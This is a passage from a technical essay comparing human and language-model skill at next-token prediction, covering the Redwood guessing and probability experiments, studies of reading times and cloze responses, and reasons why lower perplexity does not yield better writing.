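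The old result probably extends to current base models on ordinary English web text. The players' 29% accuracy doesn't depend on the model they play against, and larger models have generally been more accurate. GPT-3 already beat the players by a wide margin, so a better predictor would almost certainly beat them too.

The extension is less certain for the assistants that most people use, because post-training may have made them worse than their base models at predicting a stranger's web page. The contests also do not cover text where the person has private knowledge. Someone reading messages from a close friend may know what the friend did yesterday, which a model could not learn from general training text.

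A new contest would also be fairer if it used passages written after the model's training ended. The pages in OpenWebText have been online since 2019 or earlier, so a current model has probably trained on many of them. If players guessed whole words and the researchers scored the model on whole words too, unfamiliar tokens would no longer put the people at a disadvantage.

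## People against models at assigning probabilities

Language models learn to assign a probability to every possible next token, and top-1 accuracy barely reflects how well they do this. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that compared people with models by perplexity. People did worse than every model in the comparison, partly because it is hard for them to turn their expectations into numbers.

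### The probability game

The game showed players the opening of a web page from OpenWebText, at most 120 tokens long, and two candidates for the next token. One was the token that came next on the page, and GPT-2-small had generated the other. Players then estimated the probability that the first candidate was the real one, choosing from eleven options that ran from 99%, 90% and 80% down to 10% and 1%. In one example, a news story introduces a woman with "flying squirrels and tree branches on the brain" and breaks off at "The marketing director for the", and the two candidates are "Prairie" and "Hay".

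Comparing two tokens is far easier than assigning 50,000 probabilities, or even dividing a stake among 27 symbols as Cover and King's subjects did. Players also no longer had to know where the tokenizer splits words, because both tokens were on the screen.

Fifty-four people took part, again a mixture of Redwood staff and members of the Bountied Rationality group. They received $15 for about half an hour's work. The 2022 blog post that first reported the experiments, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, by Buck, Fabien and Lawrence, describes two sets of questions, one with 40 questions from different texts and one with 80 questions from only eight texts. Nineteen people finished the first set and eleven finished the second, which makes 19 × 40 + 11 × 80 = 1,640 comparisons. The researchers report the same total, so the data apparently come from at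 most 30 of the 54 participants.

### From comparisons to a probability

Let y be the true next token and h(y) the probability that a person gives it. The researchers can't ask for h(y) directly without revealing the answer. But if a player puts the probability of some other token x at p, given that either x or y is correct, the answer implies a ratio:

r(x, y) = h(x) / h(y) = p / (1 − p)

An answer of 80% means that the player considers x four times as likely as y. Since a person's probabilities for all the tokens must sum to 1, the ratios for all the tokens, including y itself, must sum to 1/h(y). Therefore

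h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

In an example where four tokens could follow "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". If the true token is "the", dividing each probability by 0.33 gives ratios of 1.33, 1, 0.45 and 0.24. They sum to 3.03, and 1/3.03 is 0.33, the probability of "the".

With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions for every position in the text. Most of them would be wasted, because nearly all of the sum comes from a small number of likely tokens. Importance sampling is a way of estimating the sum from a few tokens. The researchers had GPT-2-small generate tokens at random according to its own probabilities, g, so that likely tokens came up often. To correct for this, they divided each ratio by the probability of drawing that token:

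Σ r(x, y) = Σ g(x) × r(x, y)/g(x) = the average of r(X, y)/g(X) over tokens X drawn from GPT-2-small

A token drawn ten times as often as another counts one tenth as much each time, so the average over the draws estimates the full sum. The estimate tends to get closer to that sum as the number of draws grows.

Shlegeris and colleagues made one further change, which was to multiply every term by g(y), GPT-2-small's probability for the true token:

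g(y) / h(y) = the average of [g(y)/g(X)] × r(X, y)

Inverting this average gives h(y)/g(y), the person's probability for the true token relative to the model's. If a player's probabilities were identical to GPT-2-small's, every term would be exactly 1, and a single draw would give the right answer. The paper says that this reduces the variance of the estimate. It can't do so at any single position, where g(y) is the same in every term and only rescales the result. The benefit comes from averaging over positions. A surprising token is usually surprising to both people and models, so the difference between their losses should vary less from one position to the next than either loss does. The person's log loss is then

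L(human) = L(GPT-2-small) + the average of log₂[g(y)/h(y)] over positions

and the researchers can measure GPT-2-small's own loss on as much text as they like.

### A worked example

Suppose GPT-2-small gives the true token a probability of 0.2, and four draws from the model produce one wrong token twice, another wrong token once, and the true token once. When a draw matches the true token, the website skips the question and fills in a ratio of 1.

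| Draw | Model's probability g(x) | Player's ratio r(x, y) | Term: [0.2/g(x)] × r(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 (same token) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 (the true token) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.75 |

The estimate of h(y) is 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27. The player's loss at this position is 1.9 bits, better than the model's 2.3.

Suppose a fifth draw produces a rare token to which GPT-2-small assigns a probability of 0.001, and the player considers it half as likely as the true token. Its term is (0.2/0.001) × 0.5 = 100. The average of the five terms rises to 20.6, the estimate of h(y) falls to about 0.01, and the player's loss increases to 6.7 bits.

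Such a token comes up once in a thousand draws, so it should add only 0.1 to the average. A small sample nearly always leaves it out, and occasionally gives it far too much weight. These errors would cancel if the researchers averaged the terms over many positions, but they take the logarithm at each position first, which shrinks the occasional large overestimate much more than the frequent small underestimates.

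If there were ten tokens like this one, the correct average would be about 1.7 instead of 0.75. About nine times out of ten, a sample of ten draws would include none of these tokens and would understate the player's loss by about 1.2 bits. The tenth time, it would include one and overstate the loss by about 2.6 bits, which is far too little to offset the nine underestimates.

Shlegeris and colleagues checked the size of this error by applying the method to two models whose real losses they knew, GPT-2-medium and a tiny two-layer model with 14 million parameters that they had trained themselves. With about 40 draws per position, the method understated the loss by at most 0.5 bits, which was its error for the tiny model. That model's real loss was 1.3 bits higher than GPT-2-small's.

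The error for people could easily be larger than 0.5 bits, because the experiment had only about ten draws per position and people's probabilities probably differ from GPT-2-small's more than the tiny model's do. But this error makes people look better than they are, so it can't explain why they lost. GPT-2-small's loss has no such error, because all its terms equal 1.

### The scoring rule

Players knew that one of the two tokens came from a language model, and this gave them information that the researchers did not want them to use. There are two ways in which a player could end up looking at tokens x and y. Either x came from the text and y from the model, which has probability h(x)g(y) by the player's own estimate of the text, or the reverse happened, which has probability h(y)g(x). A rational player would therefore say

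P(x is the real token) = h(x)g(y) / [h(x)g(y) + h(y)g(x)]

Suppose a player thinks x has a 30% chance of coming next and y has a 10% chance, and also thinks the model would generate them at those rates. The formula gives 50%, although the player thinks x is three times as likely as y. The researchers wanted the answer 75%, which is h(x)/[h(x) + h(y)]. Someone who believed that GPT-2-small imitated web text perfectly would answer 50% to every question, and the answers would contain no information about h.

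Their solution was to weight the score by the model's probabilities. If x turns out to be the real token, the player scores g(x) log p, and if y does, the player scores g(y) log(1 − p). Multiplying each score by the chance of receiving it gives an expected score proportional to

h(x)g(y) × g(x) log p + h(y)g(x) × g(y) log(1 − p) = g(x)g(y) × [h(x) log p + h(y) log(1 − p)]

The factor g(x)g(y) now multiplies everything, so it has no effect on which p is best. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

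h(x)/p = h(y)/(1 − p), and therefore p = h(x) / [h(x) + h(y)]

This works even if players don't know the model's real probabilities. If they are wrong about g, the same wrong values enter both their estimate of which token is real and their estimate of the reward, and cancel in the same way. In the example, x and y are equally likely to be the real token, but the reward is three times as large if x is real, so the best answer is 75%. The website also adjusted the score so that an answer of 50% always earned zero points.

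However, players may not have given the answer that the derivation shows is best, and Shlegeris and colleagues call the assumption of optimal play "questionable". The website's instructions told players to imagine that the wrong token had been picked uniformly from all the others, which leads to the right strategy. But the website then asked how confident they were that token A had appeared in the original text, and the first formula gives the honest answer to that question. A player who had exactly GPT-2-small's probabilities and answered the question literally would say 50% every time. Given enough draws, the method would then score the player as if they considered all 50,000 tokens equally likely.

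The points were also poor feedback for players who wanted to learn. If the website used natural logarithms, a correct answer of 99% earned about 340 points when GPT-2-small had given the real token a probability of 0.5, but less than one point when that probability was 0.001. The rule therefore gives almost no reward for careful answers on pairs that include a rare token, even though a rare wrong token can dominate the estimate at its position. Some players told the researchers that the scoring was hard to understand.

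### Results

Shlegeris and colleagues scored GPT-2-small, GPT-2-medium and the two-layer model on the same questions and by the same method as people, except that GPT-2-small needed no estimate because it had generated the wrong tokens. People had higher perplexity than all three models. In the first version of their paper, the researchers concluded that people are worse than even a two-layer model at giving calibrated probabilities for one token against another. In the revised version, they say this of GPT-2-small instead. They also say in the revised abstract that GPT-2-large beats people. Neither experiment tested GPT-2-large, but this is a fairly safe extrapolation from the smaller models.

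The papers plot the human perplexity but don't give a figure for it. They do say that the gap between people and models was much larger than half a bit. Buck and colleagues also say that their estimate is inconsistent with Shannon's range, which they convert to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, and suggest reasons why it might be too high. The human perplexity must therefore have been above 60. The models' perplexities were close to those of the GPT-Neo models and GPT-J on the Pile, which ranged from 12 to 29.

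Restricting the analysis to the 84 of 120 positions where the true token was a complete word did not change the conclusions. This suggests that unfamiliar tokens mattered less here than in the guessing game, where the same kind of restriction narrowed the gap considerably. The researchers also recalculated the results 100 times, each time leaving out a random half of the players, and people still did worse than the models.

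Shlegeris and colleagues take the second check as evidence that a few bad players were not responsible for the result, but this evidence is weak. A random half of the players excludes any particular person half the time, but it excludes all of six particular people less than 2% of the time. If six players had misunderstood the scoring, nearly every recalculation would have included at least one of them. A more informative check would rank the players on some of the questions, then recalculate the result on the remaining questions without the lowest-ranked players.

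The researchers based their error bars on the 120 positions, because basing them on the 1,640 comparisons would understate the uncertainty. Nineteen people judging the same passage give a better estimate of human probabilities for that passage, but no information about other passages. The error bars may still be too narrow, because two thirds of the positions came from eight texts, and someone who understands a text well will tend to do well throughout it.

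### Errors that make people look worse

The estimate assumes that all players assign the same probabilities. The researchers needed this assumption to combine the players' ratios, since different players compared the true token with different wrong tokens. Buck and colleagues call the assumption "dubious", and it tends to make people look worse at prediction, because averaging the ratios amounts to averaging 1/h(y) over players, which gives the most weight to whoever gave the true token the lowest probability.

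If one player gives the true token a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.1, their losses are 1.3 and 3.3 bits, which average 2.3. With many draws, the pooled estimate of h(y) would be 0.16, a loss of 2.6 bits. Averaging the two probabilities before taking the logarithm would give 0.25, a loss of 2 bits. The pooled estimate thus makes people's score worse, whereas in Goldstein and colleagues' podcast experiment, combining people's guesses by vote improved their score. The models have no such penalty, because each has a single set of probabilities.

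The eleven-point scale also raises the measured loss. The lowest answer, 1%, implies a ratio of 1/99. If someone was certain of the true token and gave this answer for every alternative, the ratios would still sum to about 506 over 50,000 tokens, and the estimate of h(y) would be 0.002. With unlimited draws, everyone who used the scale would have a perplexity of at least 500. The experiment avoided most of this problem only because ten draws rarely include the unlikely tokens that cause it. The estimated perplexity is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and the comparison with models is fair only if the models answer on the same scale.

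Shlegeris and colleagues made this comparison by rounding the models' answers to the nearest of the eleven options. During peer review, they also tried coarser scales, one with five options from 10% to 90% and one with only 20%, 50% and 80%. Rounding to these scales raised the models' perplexity significantly but hardly changed people's.

The models score much worse when they can't distinguish 99% from 90%, which is the experiment's best evidence that calibration matters. A person who predicted as well as the models but was vague about high probabilities would also score much worse. People's answers seem to have contained little information beyond a rough level of confidence. Answering 99% instead of 90% changes the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities by a factor of 11. If GPT-2-small gives the true token 0.5 and a wrong token 0.01, a player who answers 1% for the wrong token adds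 a term of about 0.5 to the average, while a player who answers 10% adds 5.6.

One person who played the public version of the game described this problem. He said he usually knew which token was more likely, and that most of the points he lost came from failing to distinguish 90% from 99%. He scored 747 points on the set of 40 questions, compared with −55 for the two-layer model, 755 for GPT-2-small and 866 for GPT-2-medium. Another player scored 175 in a game where the two-layer model scored 921. The two-layer model's score varied so much between these games that neither result is strong evidence of the player's ability, but the first player's description fits the rounding results.

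He proposed replacing the extreme options with 5% and 95% so that poor calibration would hurt players' scores less, but this would also prevent good players from showing how sure they were. It would be better to correct the players' calibration afterwards. Researchers could raise all of a player's ratios to the same power, as a temperature setting does with a model's probabilities, choose the power that works best on half the questions, and then score the player on the other half. Any improvement would show how much the player had lost by being consistently too cautious or too confident.

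### Poor prediction or poor calibration

The probability game can't separate these two causes. Shannon's letter-guessing game helps because the subject only guesses, and the experimenter calculates the probabilities from the counts. The resulting human perplexities are 58 from Shannon's upper bound and 81 from Ren and colleagues' full data. Both are still worse than GPT-Neo-125M's perplexity of 29, by 1 to 1.5 bits.

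Those human figures are somewhat too high, because they ignore how the guesser's confidence varies from letter to letter. The adjustment based on Mahoney's compression program lowered Shannon's figure to between 25 and 47. This overlaps with the range around GPT-Neo-125M, so difficulty in stating probabilities could explain most or all of the gap between people and the smallest models. It is less likely to explain the gap between people and larger models. GPT-Neo-1.3B, at 18, is ahead of the adjusted human range by 0.5 to 1.4 bits, and GPT-J, at 12.5, by 1 to 1.9 bits. The texts differ and the conversion from letters to tokens is rough, so these gaps could be wrong by about one bit.

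Poor calibration can't be the whole explanation, because individuals also did worse than GPT-2 in the podcast experiment, where nobody had to state a probability. Linzen's reading times support the same conclusion.

Some people reply that the brain may predict text much better than its owner can report, and that only a direct recording of brain activity could measure this. They infer this hidden ability from how well people read and write, which assumes that reading and writing well require good next-token prediction. That assumption is doubtful, because GPT-2 predicts well and writes badly. Until someone can measure hidden predictions, the most reasonable conclusion is that people's very high perplexity in the Redwood game comes largely from the difficulty of stating precise probabilities, and that people do predict worse than models with a billion parameters or more, but by less than the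 perplexity suggests.

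## Why the models predict better than people

Oh and Linzen attribute the models' lead to three advantages. A language model trains on far more text than any person reads, it retains much of that text, and it has exact access to everything earlier in the passage it is predicting. Oh and Linzen want to use language models to study how people read, so they consider the lead a defect, and much of their article is about how to remove it. They call the evidence for their explanation observational and preliminary. Most of it comes from people reading ordinary articles and stories, where nobody controlled what the readers already knew.

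### Training text and lasting memory

By the age of 12, a typical English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words. Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Someone who continued at the child's rate until the age of 60 would reach 500 million words, and Llama 3's training data would still be 30,000 times as large.

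Predicting the next word sometimes requires knowing a fact. In Oh and Linzen's example, "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a reader who knows the answer expects "Tupelo", while one who never learned it or has forgotten it can only expect the name of some city. Models train on many factual texts, such as Wikipedia articles, and forget them much less easily than people do. A model can sometimes memorize a passage after seeing it only a few times, and researchers have extracted long passages from models word for word.

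In another example, the next word was "Carrington", the name of an astronomer. Oh and Linzen compared Llama 3's probabilities with the answers of 41 people who had continued the same text. The model gave high probabilities to the names of several astronomers, including Carrington. Oh and Linzen take this as a sign that the model has much more factual knowledge than the average person.

Knowledge of obscure facts probably doesn't explain most of the models' lead over people. If the next token is "Tupelo", a reader who considers 200 cities equally likely has a loss of 7.6 bits, while a model that gives it a probability of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.3. But if one token in a hundred were like this, the model's lead would be just 0.07 bits per token, and the gap between people and a model like GPT-J is probably at least ten times larger.

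Familiar wording comes up often in text. Anyone who knows the idiom "spill the beans" can predict its last word, and Oh and Linzen suggest that models have stored many more such expressions than any person has, from more dialects and more kinds of writing. A model can often even predict a famous document, such as the Declaration of Independence, accurately from memory, which few people could do.

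There is some evidence that too much of this knowledge makes a model's predictions less like a human reader's. Oh and Linzen cite a study of people reading texts in fields they knew well. Training a model on some biology or physics text made its probabilities better at predicting how these experts read, but training it on too much made them worse.

### Memory of the current text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that predict each token using a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. This process, called attention, can draw on tens of thousands of earlier words, or even millions in some models, and the record of those words doesn't fade with distance. People remember roughly what a text said but soon forget the exact words. An exact record helps with prediction because a name or topic that has come up once is likely to come up again. In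 a long Russian novel, for instance, a model can easily retrieve the name of a minor character whom most readers have forgotten.

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, measured this advantage by repeating passages. They took five passages from transcripts of spoken stories and showed each one two to four times in a row. Most passages were 50 to 65 words long. The 100 participants saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each. About every 13 words, the display stopped and showed the last ten words, and the participant had ten seconds to type the next one. Anyone who guessed wrong then saw the correct word. Participants knew the text would repeat, and half of each person's questions came at the same places in every repetition.

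Vaidya and colleagues retrained GPT-2-small to predict whole words, so the participants didn't need to know about tokens. The first time through a passage, the model was about as accurate as people. The second time, it was nearly perfect, while people improved only modestly with each repetition.

For one passage, the correlation between people's accuracy and the model's on each word was 0.87 on the first showing, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. The gap in accuracy is better evidence than this drop that people's memory differs from the model's. Once the model gets almost every word right, its scores hardly vary, so there is little for people's scores to correlate with.

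Vaidya and colleagues also found how the model did it. GPT-2-small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and each head draws on earlier words in its own way. From the sixth layer onward, some heads, called induction heads, put much of their weight on the word that followed the previous occurrence of the current word. When a 65-word passage repeats, that word is 64 places back and is the same as the word that comes next.

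To make the model's memory more like a person's, the researchers changed the attention in one layer so that distant words counted for less, following a curve like the human forgetting curve. They fitted the curve to people's answers on one passage and tested it on the other four. When they changed the sixth layer, the model's correlation with people's answers rose by about 0.2 on repeated showings and fell by only 0.03 on the first showing.

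However, the same change raised the model's perplexity on ordinary, non-repeating stories by more than 40%, or about half a bit per word. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that at least part of the model's general skill at prediction comes from its superhuman recall. The 40% figure probably overstates recall's contribution, because the change also weakened the model's attention to recent words, which matter for grammar, and the researchers did not retrain the rest of the network to compensate.

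Exact recall may also help models avoid some grammatical confusions. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", people often lose track of which animal ate the malt, and they slow down at "ate" much more than one would predict from a model's probabilities. People are also more likely than models to accept "The keys on the table is rusty", because they take the nearer noun as the subject.

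### The next word, the likely guess and the easy word

A model that predicts a text well may still be a poor guide to what people would guess, or to which words they read easily. Researchers measure these three things separately, and larger models do not improve on all of them:

| What the model has to match | How researchers measure it | Larger models are generally |
|---|---|---|
| The word that came next | Log loss or top-1 accuracy | better |
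| The words people would guess | Cloze tasks | better |
| The words people read easily | Reading times | worse |

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) compares surprisal from 17 language models with human reading times. A word's surprisal is the model's log loss on that word, and people generally take longer to read words with high surprisal. The models came from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT) and had between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories by pressing a key to reveal each word. The other came from the eye movements of ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials.

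Oh and Schuler first predicted the reading times from simple features, such as a word's length and its position in the sentence, then measured how much adding each model's surprisal improved the prediction. In all three families and on both sets of texts, the improvement shrank with each increase in model size.

The larger models erred mainly on names, other nouns and adjectives, where they predicted that people would read faster than they did. On these words, surprisal usually differed by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models, a larger difference than across all words. Oh and Schuler attribute the errors to knowledge that the larger models gained from their training text and that readers lack. But they also cite evidence that names take longer to read because they call up associations, so a reader may pause at "Presley" after "Elvis" even when fully expecting it.

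Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared people's guesses at the next word with the probabilities given by Pythia models. They used 3,085 sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each with answers from at least 100 people. The models came in seven sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and were all trained on the Pile.

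The larger models generally ranked people's answers closer to their order of popularity. For the sentence about bees, people's five most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The top five tokens from the model with 160 million parameters included "new" and "pest". The largest model's top five were "swarm", "bee", "colony" and two fragments that may be the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp".

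Even so, the largest model's probabilities were far from the shares of people who gave each answer. It gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people supplied. Jacobs and Grobol call this miscalibration, but a model can be perfectly calibrated about text and still show this pattern, because each person gives only one answer. Suppose everyone thinks "swarm" has a 40% chance of coming next, and "hive" and "nest" have 30% each. Everyone will answer "swarm", so its cloze probability will be 100%, although the right probability for predicting the text may well be 40%. The sentence openings also came from psychologists, not from published texts, so there was no true next word to check the model against.

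The results on guesses and reading times seem to conflict, since larger models match people's guesses better but their reading times worse. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that the two tasks draw on different things. Someone completing a sentence has time to consider what it means, while reading may depend more on the last few words and which words usually follow them. Larger models rely less on such short sequences. The correlation between a model's ranking of words and a ranking based on how often sequences of up to five words occur fell from 0.57 for the Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the largest. Larger models may therefore be closer to people's considered guesses but further from what guides their reading.

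The choice of words probably matters as well. The cloze data contain only words that somebody thought of, whereas the reading data also contain names and technical terms that perhaps no reader would have guessed. A large model can be closer to people than a small one on the first kind of word and further from them on the second. For example, if 60% of people give a certain answer, and its probability is 0.15 in the small model and 0.25 in the large one, the large model is closer. But if readers slow down at a name as if its surprisal were 10 bits, and its surprisal is 9 bits in the small model and 5 in the large one, the small model is closer. The large model still predicts the text better in both cases if those words came next.

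Oh and Linzen argue that people spread their expectations over more possible words than a model does. Someone who doesn't know where Elvis was born will find many cities fairly easy to read, while a model puts most of its probability on "Tupelo". They also cite a finding that flattening a model's probabilities with a higher temperature improves their fit to human data. Yet the Pythia models' predictions looked more spread out than people's guesses. These results are compatible because a person can have several continuations in mind but type only one.

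### Whether people would win with equal resources

In the online discussion of the Redwood experiments, one critic argued that the contest was unfair for reasons beyond unfamiliar tokens and lack of practice. People had to read the words on a screen and enter answers by hand, while the models received the tokens directly and had trained on vastly more text. The critic claimed that people would easily beat models limited to a person's data, computation and senses, and that the models in the experiment would score zero on its website because they could not see the screen or use a mouse.

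Another commenter agreed that people learn from much less data, but said this did not matter. He compared the models to a calculator, which does not have to see the numbers or do arithmetic with neurons for people to rely on it, because it gets the right answer. He cared about what the models could do in practice, with whatever data and equipment they had.

The critic's objection is about how well models and people learn to predict. The reply is about how well they predict now, which is what matters to anyone using a model's probabilities. The objection matters more for explaining the models' lead, and it is a good reason not to treat low perplexity as a sign of general intelligence. Nobody can remove the difference in data by giving a person more to read, because reading 15 trillion words at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take about 114,000 years.

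However, researchers can train models on less text, as teams do in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition with a limit of 100 million words. According to Oh and Linzen, these models still learn robust generalizations about language, though it is unknown whether their memory is any closer to a person's. A guessing contest between people and such models would be a fairer test of the critic's claim about data. It is plausible that people would win, but no one has run such a contest yet.

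Even if people and models learned from the same number of words, the comparison would not be entirely equal, because people also learn from their senses, for example by seeing that bananas are yellow. A comment on the forum post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that people can look for information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a model's initial training mostly uses text that others have written.

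Even with a model's resources, a brain might not become as good at next-token prediction. Nai Ding, a neuroscientist at Zhejiang University, told IBM Think that the brain sometimes sacrifices next-word prediction, especially at the start of a sentence or major phrase. He thinks the brain is also optimized to compress its memory of what it has heard or read. Training rewards a base model only for prediction.

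### Style, recall and reasoning

Much of what a good predictor has to know has little other use. Buck and colleagues point out that next-token prediction is substantially about guessing sentence structure and word choice. A reader can follow an argument without knowing whether the next sentence will begin with "but" or "however", or whether the writer prefers commas to dashes. A model that has learned how often different kinds of writers make each choice will have a lower log loss than the reader at each of these points.

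Jacobs and Grobol's data suggest that people rely little on these frequencies when they guess. The Pythia models' ranking of words correlated at 0.48 with the ranking based on short word sequences. For people's answers, that correlation was only 0.18, and the correlation with overall word frequency was close to zero. People were apparently looking for a word that made sense. Their answers to invented sentences may not reveal everything they expect when they read, but the Redwood players also had to guess.

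The models did not have to reason better than people to predict text better. In the experiment with repeated passages, GPT-2-small needed only to copy. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people considered the language models of the time worse than humans at answering questions and writing code, and that people were also well ahead on MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. A model could therefore predict text better than people while being worse at tasks that require reasoning. Those comparisons are from 2022 and don't measure the abilities of current models.

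Reasoning could still explain some of the larger models' lead. Someone who works out who committed the murder will be better at predicting the name in the detective's next sentence. Jacobs and Grobol found that larger models came closer to people's guesses while relying less on short word sequences, which suggests that part of their improvement comes from a better grasp of meaning. Oh and Schuler's results could support either explanation, because a larger model may predict a noun more accurately by remembering more facts or by inferring more from the passage, and reading times can't show which.

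Average log loss also can't show whether the models reason better than people, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on a difficult inference. Suppose one in 200 does, and that better reasoning raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. This saves 3.2 bits on that token, but only 0.016 bits per token over the whole text. The loss of GPT-Neo-1.3B is about 0.7 bits per token lower than that of GPT-Neo-125M. A model could therefore have much lower perplexity than people even if it reasoned much worse. A better test would score only the tokens that depend on an inference, in passages about invented people and events, where neither the players nor the model could rely on memorized facts.

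## Why better prediction does not bring better writing

A perfect next-token predictor would write just as people do, by the chain rule of probability. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. But an imperfect predictor can come closer to the right probabilities than people do, on average, and still write worse. Log loss measures how well a model predicts text that people write, not how good the model's own text is.

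### Covering every continuation

To get a low log loss, a predictor has to give a reasonable probability to everything people might plausibly write next, while a writer needs only one good continuation. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) therefore treats log loss as a measure of coverage.

If p(x) is the true probability of a text x and q(x) is the model's probability for it, the model's excess loss (its loss above the entropy) is

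Excess loss = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Prediction loss weights each text by how often people write it. People practically never write gibberish, so it adds practically nothing to the loss. Giving probability to gibberish raises a model's loss only indirectly, by leaving less probability for real text.

Suppose a program has the exact distribution of human text, but flips a coin before each text and writes gibberish if the coin lands tails. It gives every human text half the correct probability, which adds one bit to its log loss for the whole text. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.001 bits per token, too little for an ordinary test to detect, even though half of the program's texts are gibberish. Another program might write flawlessly, but only about football. Its log loss would be infinite on any test that included a recipe. People are more like the second program. A novelist can write a good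 chapter without knowing how a patent application or a stranger's forum post would continue.

In real models, the gibberish comes one token at a time. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, attribute it to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get too much probability. If 1% of the probability at every step goes to tokens that make no sense there, the loss rises by only 0.0145 bits per token, which raises perplexity by 1%. But as Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate, a 1% chance of error at each token makes at least one error very likely (87%) within 200 tokens.

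Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2-large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, choosing the tokens in several ways, and then measured the model's perplexity on the results:

| How the program chose tokens | Perplexity | Texts that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
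| Sampling from all the probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search looks for the most probable whole continuation by keeping several candidates (here 16) at each step. Its continuation of a news story about unicorns soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Ordinary sampling avoided loops but produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros", and its texts had a loss 0.9 bits per token higher than human text. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a given threshold, here 95%. It came closest to human text on perplexity and did best on a test that combined people's ratings of the texts with the model's probabilities.

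Nucleus sampling, however, has infinite log loss, because it gives zero probability to every token outside the set, and people regularly use such tokens. Holtzman and colleagues had to mix some of the original probabilities back in before scoring it on the combined test, because its score would otherwise have been close to zero. Cutting off the tail improves the model's writing even though it makes its predictions worse. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later explained why this works by proving that dropping every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token is one a person might have used.

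Beam search fails for a different reason, which would affect even a perfect predictor. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur, and a typical one contains about 40 tails. Similarly, ordinary text contains many words that were not the most likely choice. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so making every word as predictable as possible produces text that people would not write. They also found that GPT-2 gave a repeated phrase a higher probability each time it recurred. The copying ability that helps models predict repeated passages probably contributes to such repetitive loops.

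### Rare tokens on which the text depends

A model can predict better than a person on average and still do much worse on a few tokens. Suppose its loss is 0.05 bits lower than the person's on each of 199 tokens and 5 bits higher on the 200th. Its average loss is still lower, by about 0.025 bits per token. But if the person gives the right 200th token a probability of 0.8, the model gives it only 0.025. When writing the passage, the person would get that token right four times in five, and the model once in forty.

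Whether this ruins the text depends on the token. An author inventing a story can often choose among several continuations, and the model's other choices may be just as good. But they are worse if the token is the name of the only character who could have had the key, or the sign in the last line of a calculation.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with a proof. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it gives "her" the same probability whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". Over the two sentences, it must produce the wrong pronoun at least half the time. Splitting the probability evenly between "her" and "his" adds one bit of loss, or 0.005 bits per token in a passage of 200 tokens. Modern networks use enough context to avoid this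 particular mistake.

Training can also fail to teach the decisive token. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point. The model receives the centre, a goal at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of the links between points, and has to write out the path to the goal. Only the first step is hard. During training the model is always given the correct path so far, so it can find each later point by looking up the next link. It soon learns to do this, and then learns nothing more from the later steps. To choose the first step, it would have to trace the path back from the goal, and it now has to learn that whole procedure from a single token per puzzle.

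The researchers trained a small transformer, GPT-2-large, and Mamba (which is not a transformer) on up to 200,000 puzzles until they made no mistakes on those puzzles. On new puzzles of the same size, the models did no better than someone picking a path at random. When the researchers chose the first step at random, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Even models trained from scratch could solve the puzzle when the answers in the training data ran backwards from the goal, so it was not too hard for the networks.

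Average scores would make this failure look mild. If a model choosing between two four-step paths is evenly split on the first step and certain of the other three, its loss is 0.25 bits per token and its top-1 accuracy is about 88%, but half its answers lead to the wrong place.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same thing happens with stories. An author may have to invent a backstory before writing the conflict that the backstory will later resolve. A model trained on the finished novel can learn to predict the resolution from the pages before it, without learning how to plan the conflict. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect such a model to introduce arbitrary conflicts and then resolve them in contrived ways, but admit that this is difficult to test.

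The puzzle proves that next-token training can fail in this way, but not that it often does on ordinary text. Writers commonly explain their reasoning before they state a conclusion, and other research has found that models can learn tasks with many steps through next-token training when the text spells out the steps first. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success in preventing the failure, mostly on easier puzzles, by hiding the earlier part of the answer during training so that the model had to work out the whole path at once. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this method did not work consistently.

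### Small errors over a long text

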